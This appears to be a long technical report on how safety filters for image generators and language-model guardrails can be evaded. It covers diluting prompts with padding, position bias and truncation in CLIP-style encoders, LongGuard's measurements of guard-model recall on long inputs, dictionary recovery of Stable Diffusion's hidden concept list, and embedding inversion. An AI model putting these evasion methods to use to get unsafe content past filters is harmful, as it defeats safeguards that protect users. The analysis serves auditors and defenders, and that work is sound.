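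An output filter checks AI-generated pictures, so the lower figure matters more, though it may differ from the filter's performance in everyday use. Qu and colleagues collected the pictures by searching for unsafe keywords, so many of the harmless ones probably resembled unsafe ones, which makes them harder to classify than pictures of dolphins or soup. The labels are also uncertain, since the three researchers who assigned them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

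The gallery may also have distorted the results. Most of its pictures came from Stable Diffusion, and some users may have had the filter switched on. If so, the filter would have removed the unsafe pictures it detects most easily before they reached the gallery, leaving a harder set for the test. Qu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, which would affect the other classifiers less.

A classifier trained on AI-generated pictures scored higher on them than on real-world pictures (0.815 versus 0.692), while two trained on real photographs scored lower on the generated ones. Qu and colleagues grouped the declining classifiers' mistakes and noticed two recurring features, an artistic style and a grid of several small pictures. They did not measure how cluttered the pictures were, so the drop from 0.833 to 0.727 does not measure the effect of dilution, although dilution may have contributed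 to it.

### What the grid test measured

The grid layout looks like a case of dilution, and Qu and colleagues tested it separately. They chose 40 unsafe pictures from the web that a classifier had correctly identified, and made variations of each in grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4. After they discarded cases where editing had altered the content, 17 originals remained, with three grids each. The proportion that the classifiers identified correctly generally fell as the grids grew.

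The test covered three classifiers, NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16, but not Stable Diffusion's filter, which works differently. Two of the three use CLIP, but with a trained component instead of a fixed list of phrases. The test also started from pictures that the classifiers had got right, so any change in their answers could only lower the result. Comparing the results with those for a harmless edit of the same pictures would have shown how much of the fall was due to the grid.

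What the result means depends on what filled the other squares. The researchers describe rebuilding one image as a grid of smaller images and mention no harmless pictures, so every square most likely held a copy of the same unsafe picture, although they don't say so. A grid of 16 bicycles contains nothing except bicycles, even though each one is small. The bicycle's share in the toy model would still be 1, so the score should not fall.

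On that reading, the test measured the effect of shrinking and repeating a subject, with no irrelevant content to dilute it. This suggests that size and layout alone can mislead a classifier. A test of dilution would put one bicycle among 15 harmless pictures and compare the result with that for a single bicycle of the same size on a blank background.

Qu and colleagues also tested very slight changes to the pixels of finished pictures. Faint random noise had no effect on Stable Diffusion's filter, which still correctly classified every sampled picture it had got right before. Changes that an algorithm calculated with full access to the filter were far more effective, and the strongest method defeated it every time. However, the attacker must alter the picture before the filter checks it, which someone using a hosted generator normally can't do.

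### What dilution costs the attacker

Extra words in a prompt change an output filter's score only if they change the picture, so they have to add visible content to the scene. That content leaves less room for the subject the person wanted.

When a prompt contains irrelevant detail, the generator may draw the subject smaller, move it into the background or leave it out. Abbasi and colleagues found that the order of objects in a prompt affected how prominent they were in Stable Diffusion's pictures. They traced this to CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses to read prompts. When a caption named four objects, its embedding was closest to the first object's in 50 percent of cases and to the fourth's in 7 percent. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found a similar bias in longer texts. CLIP became worse at finding the picture that matched a caption when the researchers put empty sentences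 in front of it. Added text can therefore weaken a subject's influence on the picture before the output filter checks it.

A long prompt for a bicycle in a crowded market will sometimes produce a market with no bicycle. The filter is right to allow that picture, so a study that counted every unblocked result as a bypass would exaggerate the filter's weakness. Rando and colleagues appear to have avoided this mistake, because their figure of one half refers to explicit pictures that passed the filter. The other half may include pictures the filter blocked and pictures in which the subject never appeared.

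How much dilution helps an attacker depends on the picture they want. It does little for someone who wants a large, clear bicycle, because the bicycle will dominate the embedding however long the prompt was, but it helps more if a small bicycle in a busy street is enough. A person can recognise a bicycle that fills a tenth of a photograph, and the toy model lets one through at any share below a half. Policies on explicit images usually apply to the whole picture even if only a small part of it breaks the rules, so these pictures can still be serious failures.

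This limit also depends on the generator. If a newer model can draw every item in a long prompt and still keep the main subject recognisable, its users lose less by adding detail. An operator who replaces the generator but keeps the 2022 filter would therefore need to measure the bypass rate again.

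## How padding weakens filters that read text

Padding can also weaken a prompt filter, which scores the user's words before the model generates an image. Spammers used the same technique in the early 2000s, padding their messages with words typical of ordinary email, and researchers measured how well it worked against the spam filters of the time.

### Good words and random words

In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters that they had trained on 500,000 messages, which Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Both filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. In the simpler one, a naive Bayes filter, the total was

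score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term depends on how common spam is overall. Each word then adds a term comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Words more common in spam raise the score, those more common in legitimate mail lower it, and those equally common in both add log 1, which is zero.

Suppose the road-safety charity uses a filter of this kind on prompts, with a threshold of 1.0. If a prompt contains "bicycle" and "pedals", with invented weights of 1.6 and 0.4, its score is 2.0.

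| Words added | Their weights | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 | blocked |
| Random: "quartz", "ledger", "violin" | +0.05, +0.02, −0.01 | 2.06 | blocked |
| Typical of permitted requests: "soup", "teapot", "kitten" | −0.40, −0.35, −0.30 | 0.95 | allowed |

Random words fail because their weights are close to zero and some are positive. In the real filters, the average dictionary word made a message look slightly more like spam. Lowd and Meek put this down to the many spam messages that already contained random words. (They call this tactic a "dictionary attack", but it has nothing to do with recovering an encoded concept list.)

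Adding better-chosen words did get spam past the filters. Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a sender would need to get half of the blocked spam through. Using the most common English words, the sender would need between about 850 and 2,100. Using the best lists of words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, the sender would need 112 against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the other. But a list that worked well against one filter could work poorly against the other. The 112-word list came from news articles, and the sender would have needed 735 words from the same source to get the same result against the second filter.

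A sender who could test messages against the filter needed far fewer words, only 29 and 9. Finding them took more than 60,000 test messages on average, which a hosted service could notice and limit.

The evidence on random words is not quite unanimous. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published tests. In one of his own, only 0.04 percent of spam padded with random words got through. Another team beat one popular filter by adding 100 random words to each message but failed against a second filter. Critics objected that the team's test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters use.

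Graham-Cumming also quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who argued in 2002 that a spammer can't guess the most innocent words in each recipient's mail, which are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their job. This protects a filter trained on one person's mail. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on mail from many users, so a single word list worked on everyone. A hosted image generator also lacks this protection, because it usually applies the same prompt filter to all its users.

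Padding cut the amount of spam the two filters blocked by between 63 and 99.9 percent. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on padded messages, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the padding in the new test came from the same word lists, so the result shows that a filter can learn to discount known good words. Catching a sender with a new list would require retraining the filter again.

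### Three effects that look alike

The spam filters added up word weights, so good words lowered the score by offsetting the weights of spam words. Strictly speaking, this was not dilution, because a thousand words with a weight of zero would have left the score unchanged.

If a filter instead averages its weights, adding eight neutral words to the charity's two-word request lowers the average from 1.0 to 0.2. The person adding them doesn't need to know which words the filter weights favourably. This is the same kind of dilution as in the toy model for pictures.

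Padding can also lower a score without any averaging. Many text encoders give less weight to later words (position bias), so filler at the start of a prompt weakens whatever follows it. Encoders also ignore any text beyond a maximum length (truncation). An auditor can tell averaging, position bias and truncation apart by changing a prompt in different ways. The table shows what each effect would do on its own.

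| Change to a prompt containing "bicycle" | Averaging | Position bias | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text after the word | score falls | no change | no change |
| Add neutral text before the word | score falls | score falls | no change until the word passes the limit, then the filter misses it |
| Move the word from start to end, adding nothing | no change | score falls | no change unless the word passes the limit |

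The distinction matters because retraining an encoder to make better use of later words will not help if the filter never receives those words.

### Position bias in CLIP and similar encoders

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* tested the effect of putting an empty sentence, "This is a photo.", in front of captions one to five times. The captions were the first two sentences of longer descriptions and averaged 46.6 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Accuracy at matching captions with pictures fell much further in the SigLIP models than in CLIP.

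This test mixes the three effects. The empty sentences push the caption back, but they also add text, and with five of them some longer captions must have run past the encoder's limit. Truncation can't explain much of SigLIP's result, because its accuracy dropped sharply after only one or two empty sentences. In a cleaner test in the same paper, the researchers swapped the caption's two sentences, which changed the order without adding text. Accuracy fell by up to 8.5 points on one collection of pictures, with the newer SigLIP model losing the most. On another collection, the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP hardly changed.

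Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, tested the effect of position without competing text. They divided each caption into six segments, kept one, replaced the rest with blank padding tokens and moved the remaining segment to different positions. Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP for longer texts, found the right picture 58.1 percent of the time with the opening segment at the start and 27.8 percent of the time with the same segment at the end. The drop came from position, because there were no other words to average with.

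Part of the cause is that people tend to put the main subject first in captions, and an encoder can learn to rely on that. When Wu and Albreiki trained a version of the model on captions with the sentences in random order, the drop shrank from 30 points to 20.

Averaging and position bias can also occur together. CLIP normally takes a text's embedding from a single marker at the end. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* tested a version of Long-CLIP trained to average all the tokens instead. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its score by 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 for the usual design.

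Encoders built only for text show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embeddings of whole documents with those of their parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the average similarity to the whole was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. This is weaker evidence of position bias, because the opening of a document often summarises the rest and would resemble the whole even if the encoder treated every position equally.

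### Text beyond the limit

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or about three or four sentences. In one of the datasets used in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, the full descriptions average 141.5 tokens, so only about the first half of a typical one fits.

A prompt filter that stops at 77 tokens leaves a gap only if the generator reads further. If both stop there, mentioning a bicycle after that point can't put one in the picture, so the filter can safely ignore it. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* replaced the text encoder in the image generator SDXL with ones that accept 248 tokens, and the pictures then included details from late in a long prompt. A 77-token filter in front of that generator would check less than a third of a 248-token prompt. An operator can find this gap by comparing the two limits, without testing any prompts.

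### LongGuard's measurements

The most detailed study of dilution in text concerns safeguards for chatbots. These filters are language models that classify a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) padded short texts with known labels from 17 public test sets with Wikipedia passages, after discarding any passage that a group of filters classified as unsafe. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and the short text appeared at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between.

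Across 13 filters, average recall of the unsafe texts fell from 76.0 percent at 256 words to 25.1 percent at 32,768. The paper lists 15 filters because two appear twice, at a strict and a loose setting. Including the loose settings changes the averages to 73.1 and 23.0 percent.

A padded input is longer than the original, and the unsafe part makes up less of it. To separate these two effects, Chen and colleagues built a second set of inputs by repeating the unsafe text until it reached the same total length, so that the whole input remained unsafe. Recall on these inputs fell from 85.4 to 67.5 percent. Length alone therefore lowered recall by about 18 points, while length and harmless filler together lowered it by 51. The other 33 points, nearly two-thirds of the drop, came from using filler in place of unsafe text.

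This comparison doesn't isolate dilution perfectly. Repetition gives a filter many chances to detect the unsafe text, and it puts a copy at every position, so it removes position bias as well as dilution. In these tests, recall on 16,384-word user requests was 31 points higher when the unsafe text was at the start or end than when it was somewhere in the middle.

Another experiment avoids the problem by using a single copy. Chen and colleagues tested six of the filters on inputs of at least 8,192 words. When they hid the filler and left only the unsafe text visible, recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they instead hid the unsafe text and showed an equal amount of filler, the filters still flagged 24.0 percent of inputs. The improvement therefore came from removing the filler while keeping the unsafe text, not just from shortening the input. The 24 percent also means that some of the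 apparent catches in the recall figures must have been false alarms that happened to fall on unsafe inputs.

Chen and colleagues also examined the same six filters' attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the output. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the total attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3 to 5, while its share of the words fell by a factor of 128. The filters therefore still concentrate on the unsafe text, but not enough to make up for the filler.

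The averages conceal large differences between filters, as these recall figures show.

| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of 13 | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 25.1% |

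WildGuard collapsed partly because, at the greatest length, about 40 percent of its outputs were not usable verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. For most filters, however, long inputs mainly caused them to label unsafe material as safe, while their accuracy on harmless texts changed little on average. The type of filler made only a moderate difference. When chat transcripts, computer code or Chinese text replaced English Wikipedia, the average recall of six filters still fell by 33 to 41 points.

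### Two other tests with harmless text

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, fixed the number of harmful sentences at a value between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones up to a total of 200. They asked three general-purpose language models to list the harmful sentences by number. With more harmless sentences in the input, the models found fewer of the harmful ones, and a larger proportion of the sentences they listed were harmless. Having more harmless sentences creates more opportunities for false positives, which partly explains the second result but doesn't explain why the models missed more harmful sentences.

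Adding sentences also lengthened the input, so this test alone can't separate dilution from length. Another of their experiments separates them by holding length fixed. At lengths from 600 to 6,000 tokens, they raised the harmful share of the input from 5 to 50 percent, and recall rose with it. This result agrees with LongGuard and doesn't rely on copies of a single text.

However, the models had a harder task than a filter does. They often estimated correctly how much of a text was harmful but picked out the wrong sentences. A filter that gives one verdict on the whole text doesn't need to find every harmful sentence, so it might have blocked many of these inputs.

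In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues gave five language-model filters 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9 percent of cases on average, and 72 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding more, up to ten, had little further effect on the number. The researchers concluded that length was probably not the main cause.

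The direction of the changes gives some support to dilution, though. For two of the filters, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, only about half of the changes were for the worse with one passage, compared with 75 and 95 percent with ten. A little extra text seems to have changed these filters' judgments in both directions, and more of it pushed them towards missing the harmful request.

### How far this applies to image prompts

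None of these tests used a filter for image prompts, and the largest effects occurred in texts far longer than most people write to request a picture. LongGuard's shortest inputs, at 256 words, are more than three times CLIP's limit, so a generator that reads prompts only through CLIP could not read any of them in full.

At that shortest length, recall was only 9.4 points lower with filler than with repeated text, and repetition may have accounted for some of that gap. Checking the input in separate pieces, which helped considerably with long texts, brought no improvement at 256 words. A prompt of two or three sentences is unlikely to reduce recall by 50 points. The tests by She and colleagues used passages closer to that length, each with at least 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. They suggest that a paragraph of irrelevant text can change some verdicts, but don't establish how often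 this would happen with image prompts.

The kind of filter matters as much as the length of the prompt. A filter that searches for the word "bicycle" will find it however many other words surround it, as long as the filter reads the whole prompt. A filter that compares a single embedding of the prompt with a concept list is more vulnerable to padding, and the tests on CLIP and other encoders are the most relevant evidence. But those tests measured how well a model matched texts with pictures, or how closely part of a document resembled the whole, so we can't use a 10-point loss in matching accuracy to work out how many prompts would drop below a filter's threshold. For a filter that is a language model, LongGuard and the work by She and colleagues are more relevant evidence.

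Padding also has a drawback in image prompts that it lacks in spam. A person reading an email can ignore a block of irrelevant words, but an image generator may draw them and depict the bicycle less well. The image must also pass any output filter.

Long inputs are a realistic concern when people request pictures through a chatbot and the filter reads the whole conversation. A conversation can easily reach hundreds or thousands of words, and the earlier messages may have no effect on the picture. In LongGuard's tests with real chat transcripts as filler, the average recall of six filters fell from 68.7 percent at 256 words to 59.3 percent at 512 and 44.0 percent at 2,048. An operator who tests such a filter only on single prompts would overestimate its recall in conversations.

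## How the filter's hidden concept list was recovered

Stable Diffusion's developers published the image filter's 20 concepts only as embeddings, each a list of 768 numbers. By October 2022, less than two months after the release, Rando and colleagues had worked out 17 of the phrases exactly and come close on the other three. They had no method for turning an embedding back into words, so they used a dictionary attack, a technique that had already worked against passwords in the 1970s. They encoded thousands of likely words and compared the results with the published embeddings to find matches.

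### Guessing passwords

Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, described how the UNIX operating system stored users' passwords only in encoded form. When someone logged in, the system encoded what they typed and compared the result with the stored code. The code was hard to reverse, and more than five years of attempts to find a general method for doing so had produced little of use to an intruder.

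An intruder with a copy of the codes could guess passwords instead. Encoding and checking one guess took 1.25 milliseconds on a computer of the time, so trying all 250,000 words in a large dictionary took about five minutes. When Morris and Thompson tried this on 3,289 real passwords, the dictionary alone found about a third. Adding short, simple strings of characters to the search brought the total to 86 percent.

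A code protects its input only if there are too many possible inputs to try, however complicated the code looks. One computer centre gave its users random-looking passwords of eight letters and digits. Trying every such string would have taken 112 years, but the program that made the passwords could produce only a small number of different ones. A friendly user tested them all in about a minute and found every password the program had issued.

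### Why a concept list is easier to guess

A filter's developer has less freedom to choose obscure concepts than a user has to choose an obscure password, because a concept is useful only if CLIP has learned to connect it with pictures. The string "xq7vtr", for example, is harder to guess than "bicycle" but would be useless as a concept. Concepts therefore tend to be short, common phrases, and an outsider who knows roughly what a filter blocks can guess which ones to try first.

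Embeddings also reveal when a guess is close, because CLIP was trained to put similar meanings close together. Password systems normally avoid this by using a cryptographic hash, a code designed so that changing one letter of the input produces a completely different result. With a hash, if the answer is "bicycle", the guess "bicycles" looks as wrong as "soup".

Suppose the road-safety charity has hidden the concept "red bicycle" in its filter. The similarities below are invented.

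| Guess | Similarity to the stored embedding | Result with a cryptographic hash |
|---|---|---|
| "soup" | 0.70 | no match |
| "red" | 0.84 | no match |
| "bicycle" | 0.91 | no match |
| "red bicycle" | 1.00 | match |

The embedding scores for "red" and "bicycle" give an attacker a reason to try the two words together, whereas the first three guesses at a hash don't help in choosing the fourth.

A high score is harder to interpret than this example implies, because even unrelated texts can have quite similar CLIP embeddings. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) compared the names of ten everyday categories, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 other labels, most of them unrelated. The average similarity was typically about 0.75. The SpLiCE paper's average of 0.3 between texts came from full captions, whereas Goodge and colleagues put each label into the same sentence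 template, which probably made their texts more alike. They also used a smaller version of CLIP than Stable Diffusion's filter does.

Neither figure is a reliable baseline for single words in that filter, so a guess that scores 0.93 might be far above the scores of unrelated words or only moderately above them. Someone searching for a concept can still rank the guesses, and a score of 1 confirms that a guess is correct.

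UNIX also had a defence that this kind of filter can't use. The system added a random number, called a salt, to each password before encoding it, and stored the number beside the code. Every password then had 4,096 possible codes, so an intruder could no longer encode a guess once and compare it with every user's code. Salting works because the user types the same password each time, so the system can repeat the calculation. An image filter instead receives a picture and has to measure how close it is to the hidden phrase, so the phrase's stored code must preserve closeness.

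### Counting the guesses

The size of a search is often measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of guesses. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the uncertainty is

one word: log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits

two words in order: log₂(10,000²) ≈ 26.6 bits

three words in order: log₂(10,000³) ≈ 39.9 bits

Rando and colleagues reported that their single-word search took about a minute on a graphics card that cost less than a dollar to rent. The times below assume 10,000 guesses a minute, which is somewhat slower than the real rate because their dictionary contained more than 10,000 words.

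| Hidden phrase | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10,000 | 1 minute |
| Two words | 100 million | 7 days |
| Three words | 1 trillion | 190 years |

Trying every pair would therefore be practical on one card, though trying every group of three would not. But these figures assume that near misses give no help, as with a hash. Suppose the searcher keeps the ten single words that score highest against a hidden two-word phrase. If both words of the phrase are among them, the searcher has only 100 ordered pairs to test. If only one is, the searcher can combine each of the ten with every word in the vocabulary, in both orders, which makes 200,000 pairs and takes about 20 minutes to compute.

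The shortcut depends on the phrase being close in meaning to its separate words. It might fail for "hot dog", since neither "hot" nor "dog" has much to do with sausages.

Thirteen bits is also too high an estimate for many single-word concepts, because it treats all 10,000 words as equally likely. If the searcher knows the filter's subject and can narrow the candidates to 256 words, only 8 bits remain. A longer list of concepts adds little work, because the slow step is encoding a guess, and the program can then compare the result with all 20 stored embeddings almost at once. Morris and Thompson had noted that the same is true of files of unsalted passwords.

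Auditors can use similar scores when they have no stored code. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) deals with image generators in which somebody has deliberately hidden a concept. The auditor collects the generator's pictures and searches CLIP's vocabulary for words that, when added to the original prompt, best match those pictures on average. The search needs no access to the generator's internals, but it lacks the certainty of a dictionary attack because it compares words with pictures, and even the correct words won't score 1.

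### What the search found

The search required the same encoder the filter used, because a different one would give different numbers for the same word. The filter's documentation didn't name the encoder, but Rando and colleagues found the name in a proposed code change that the developers had not yet merged. Newer attacks that reconstruct text from embeddings have a similar requirement. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all those it reviewed need either access to the encoder or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

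The researchers built their dictionary from the 10,000 most common English words and four specialised lists covering offensive words, body parts and the names of large online forums. A word with a similarity of 1 to a stored embedding counted as an exact match. For each concept without an exact match, they recorded the ten closest words and used them to guess longer phrases by hand. They recovered at least two of the multi-word concepts this way. The reported time of one minute covers only the automatic search, and they didn't say how long the manual guessing took.

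| Type of concept | Total | Exact matches | Similarity of the best guess for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17 | 15 | 0.93 and 0.95 |
| Special care | 3 | 2 | 0.94 |

After they released the paper, someone told them that the list already existed in plain text in a code repository belonging to LAION, the organisation behind the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The repository's introductory page, LAION's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), describes a different filter, a small trained classifier that scores a picture's embedding between 0 and 1, and doesn't mention the list. Stable Diffusion's developers also hadn't pointed to the repository when someone publicly asked them what the hidden concepts were.

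The plain list confirmed the exact matches, which were already close to certain because two different phrases are very unlikely to have embeddings that point in exactly the same direction. The list was more useful for the three guesses, which were all slightly wrong. Two had nearly the same meaning as the real phrase, and the third used a general word for a person where the real phrase referred to a child.

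One of the blocked concepts concerned children, but an auditor with only the guess would have thought that children appeared only among the special care concepts, which can't block a picture by themselves. A similarity of 0.93 was enough to identify the general subject but not the most important word, so an auditor should report a near match as a guess, even when the score is high.

Stable Diffusion's filter uses only three of the five special care concepts on LAION's list, and the difference remains unexplained. The developers may have dropped two on purpose or worked from another version of the list. A plain-text list found elsewhere doesn't prove what a particular filter contains, but an auditor with the encoder can check by encoding each listed phrase and comparing the results with the filter's stored embeddings.

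### What the plain list added

Recovering the list did little to help people evade the filter. They could already score pictures on their own copy and dilute prompts without knowing the concepts' names. Knowing the blocked words doesn't help a user choose synonyms either, because the filter doesn't check the prompt. An evader can learn from the list that violent subjects will pass, but could have learned the same from a single violent request.

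The developers' reasons for hiding the concepts are not entirely clear. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content, which the encoding did, since people reading the code saw numbers instead of sexual terms. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the Hugging Face user natolambert proposed wording for Stable Diffusion's public description that gave another reason, which was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The encoding was a weak obstacle to reverse-engineering.

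The list was more useful to people running a service that relied on the filter. Without the names, an app's operator would know only that a picture had exceeded, say, the sixth threshold. The recovered names let Rando and colleagues explain why the filter blocked the swimming-pool pictures, and they published an online tool that shows which concepts any picture matches.

The names also show what the developers left out. An operator who sees a few violent test pictures pass can't tell whether the filter narrowly missed them or was never designed to catch them. A lower threshold might help in the first case. But violence wasn't on this filter's list, so the operator needs another concept or another filter. Lowering the existing thresholds would mainly block more harmless pictures that resemble sexual ones.

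Researchers have since used this knowledge to design and interpret tests. When Qu and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion's filter on sexual content, they left blank its results for their ten other categories of unsafe image. A score of zero for violence would have suggested that the filter was meant to detect violence and had failed.

*Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion's filter on a wider range of harms. The researchers ran a public contest to find prompts that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures, then ran the filter on the pictures. It flagged only 40 percent of those that people judged unsafe and about 4 percent of those they judged safe. Citing the recovered list, the researchers explained that the filter focuses on sexual content and would probably miss violence and harmful stereotypes.

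That explanation probably accounts for only some of the misses. People had marked 805 of the contest's pictures as sexually explicit, while violence, bias, hate and all other harms together received 388 labels. Sexual pictures therefore seem to have made up well over half of the unsafe ones. A filter that caught all of them and nothing else would have flagged considerably more than 40 percent, so this one must also have missed many of the sexual pictures it was built to catch. The contest rewarded people for finding failures, so the rate is a poor estimate for ordinary use. Still, the filter can detect a concept poorly even when that concept is on its list.

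### GitHub Copilot's hidden words

A hidden list can also cover more than users would expect. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, recovered a list of blocked words from GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. According to NYU's *Banned*, the software came with 1,170 words in hashed form. Copilot would not respond to text containing these words or produce them itself. Besides insults and obscenities, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

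Dolan-Gavitt called the method "not a very sophisticated approach". Some of the entries looked to him more like attempts to avoid embarrassing the company than to protect users from offensive text, which nobody could have checked from the hashes alone.

Copilot's filter looked for exact words, so it could store hashes instead of embeddings. With a good hash, an attacker can't tell whether a wrong guess was close. That matters less when every entry is a single word, because an attacker with a vocabulary of 10,000 words has only that many guesses to try, or about 13 bits. Unless the developer has salted the hashes, anyone with the hash function can also compare each guess with all 1,170 of them in one step.

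Knowing the blocked words helps more with evading a word filter like Copilot's than with evading Stable Diffusion's. A programmer who learns that Copilot stops at a certain word can use another word with a similar meaning, which the filter can't detect. Someone who learns that an image filter blocks "bicycle" still has to produce a picture of a bicycle that CLIP doesn't match to that concept.

The programmers who ran into Copilot's filter were often doing ordinary work. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion among GitHub users, one person reported that the assistant stopped helping with code that contained the word "gender", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Another worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are routine database categories. Because the list was hidden, users who triggered a false positive had trouble telling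 whether they had met a deliberate rule or a software fault. These complaints don't show how often the filter interfered with harmless code.

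## Whether a concept list can or should be kept secret

Rando and colleagues recovered Stable Diffusion's concept list because they had its stored codes, could encode guesses the same way, and had a fair idea of what the developers would want to block. A developer who wants to keep a list secret has to keep at least one of these from outsiders. That is difficult with a filter people download, because the filter can't run without its codes.

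### Salts, keys and hashes

A salt, the random number that UNIX added to each password before encoding it, does little to protect the list in a downloaded filter. The filter needs the salt to check prompts, so the salt comes with the download and an outsider can add it to every guess. Giving each entry its own salt does slow the search. With a list as long as GitHub Copilot's 1,170 blocked words, trying a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take 11.7 million calculations instead of 10,000.

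The filter would also have to encode every word of every prompt with each of the 1,170 salts, or 23,400 calculations for a 20-word prompt. The outsider's whole search therefore takes only as many calculations as filtering 500 such prompts. A slower code wouldn't change that ratio, because it would slow the filter and the search equally.

Something like a salt is possible for embeddings too. The developer can rotate all the stored embeddings in the same random way and have the filter rotate each picture's embedding to match. If R is the rotation, v the picture's embedding and c the concept's, then

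cos(Rv, Rc) = cos(v, c)

so the filter's decisions stay the same. But the filter has to contain R, and anyone with a copy can apply R to their guesses. Keeping R on a server would turn it into a secret key. It would then protect the list from a thief who copied the codes without the key, but a filter that runs entirely on the user's computer can't use a key in this way.

Stable Diffusion's developers could also have trained their own image and text encoders and released only the image encoder, since the filter never encodes text. Outsiders couldn't then have encoded the word "bicycle", but they could have run photographs of bicycles through the filter and learned that it blocks them. Training new encoders on the scale of CLIP would also be expensive, and it would hide only the exact wording of 20 phrases.

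A cryptographic hash would hide near misses, but for the same reason an image filter can't use it to measure how close a new picture is to a concept. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) describes how WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, worked around this. WeChat compared the hash of each image sent in a chat with an index of hashes of banned images. When the researchers altered a banned file without changing how the picture looked, WeChat delivered it the first time but blocked it when they sent it again seconds later. After the first delivery, slower software had recognised the picture by its appearance or the text in it and added the new hash to the index.

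WeChat needed similarity matching to find banned images, and used hashes only to block repeat copies quickly. An image generator would gain very little from a hash index, because nearly every picture it makes is new.

### Recovering text without a word list

Longer phrases are harder to guess, but an outsider can still try to reconstruct them from their embeddings. Twelve words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁸ sequences, far too many to try. Reconstructing a text from its embedding, called embedding inversion, doesn't require trying them all. It often starts with a rough attempt and changes the words to bring the attempt's embedding closer to the target.

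Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested inversion on CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in Stable Diffusion's filter. They encoded 100 random COCO captions and tried to reconstruct each one from its embedding, starting from random text and using full access to the encoder's internals. On average, the reconstructions contained 34.4 percent of the original words, in any order. They mostly lost the word order, scoring 8.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which takes order into account.

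The 34.4 percent includes words such as "a" and "on", so it doesn't mean that the method recovered a third of the meaning. But one or two informative words would give someone a good start on a dictionary search. The reconstructions averaged 0.89 in similarity to the originals despite missing about two-thirds of the words, which is another reason not to treat a high score as proof of a correct guess.

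Abad Rocamora and colleagues also retrained the encoder so that changing a character of text would have less effect on the embedding. This made inversion easier, raising the share of recovered words to 46.4 percent. A developer who protects a prompt filter against misspellings this way may therefore make its concept list easier to recover. Stable Diffusion's filter uses the ordinary encoder, and its concepts are much shorter than captions, so neither percentage estimates how much of the list an attacker could recover by inversion.

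With some encoders, whole sentences can also be recovered exactly. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested two commercial text encoders, from OpenAI and Mistral, and an older open one, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of each type, each 60 to 80 characters long (about a dozen words). The table shows how many they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

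| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The attacker in this study knows which encoder produced the embeddings and can send it new texts, but can't see inside it. For each encoder, Elaasar and Lopes trained inversion models on about 8.8 million web passages. Training took about 60 hours on five graphics cards for the OpenAI encoder. They then allowed up to five rounds of correction for each text. The results come from a single training run, with no estimate of how much they would vary between runs.

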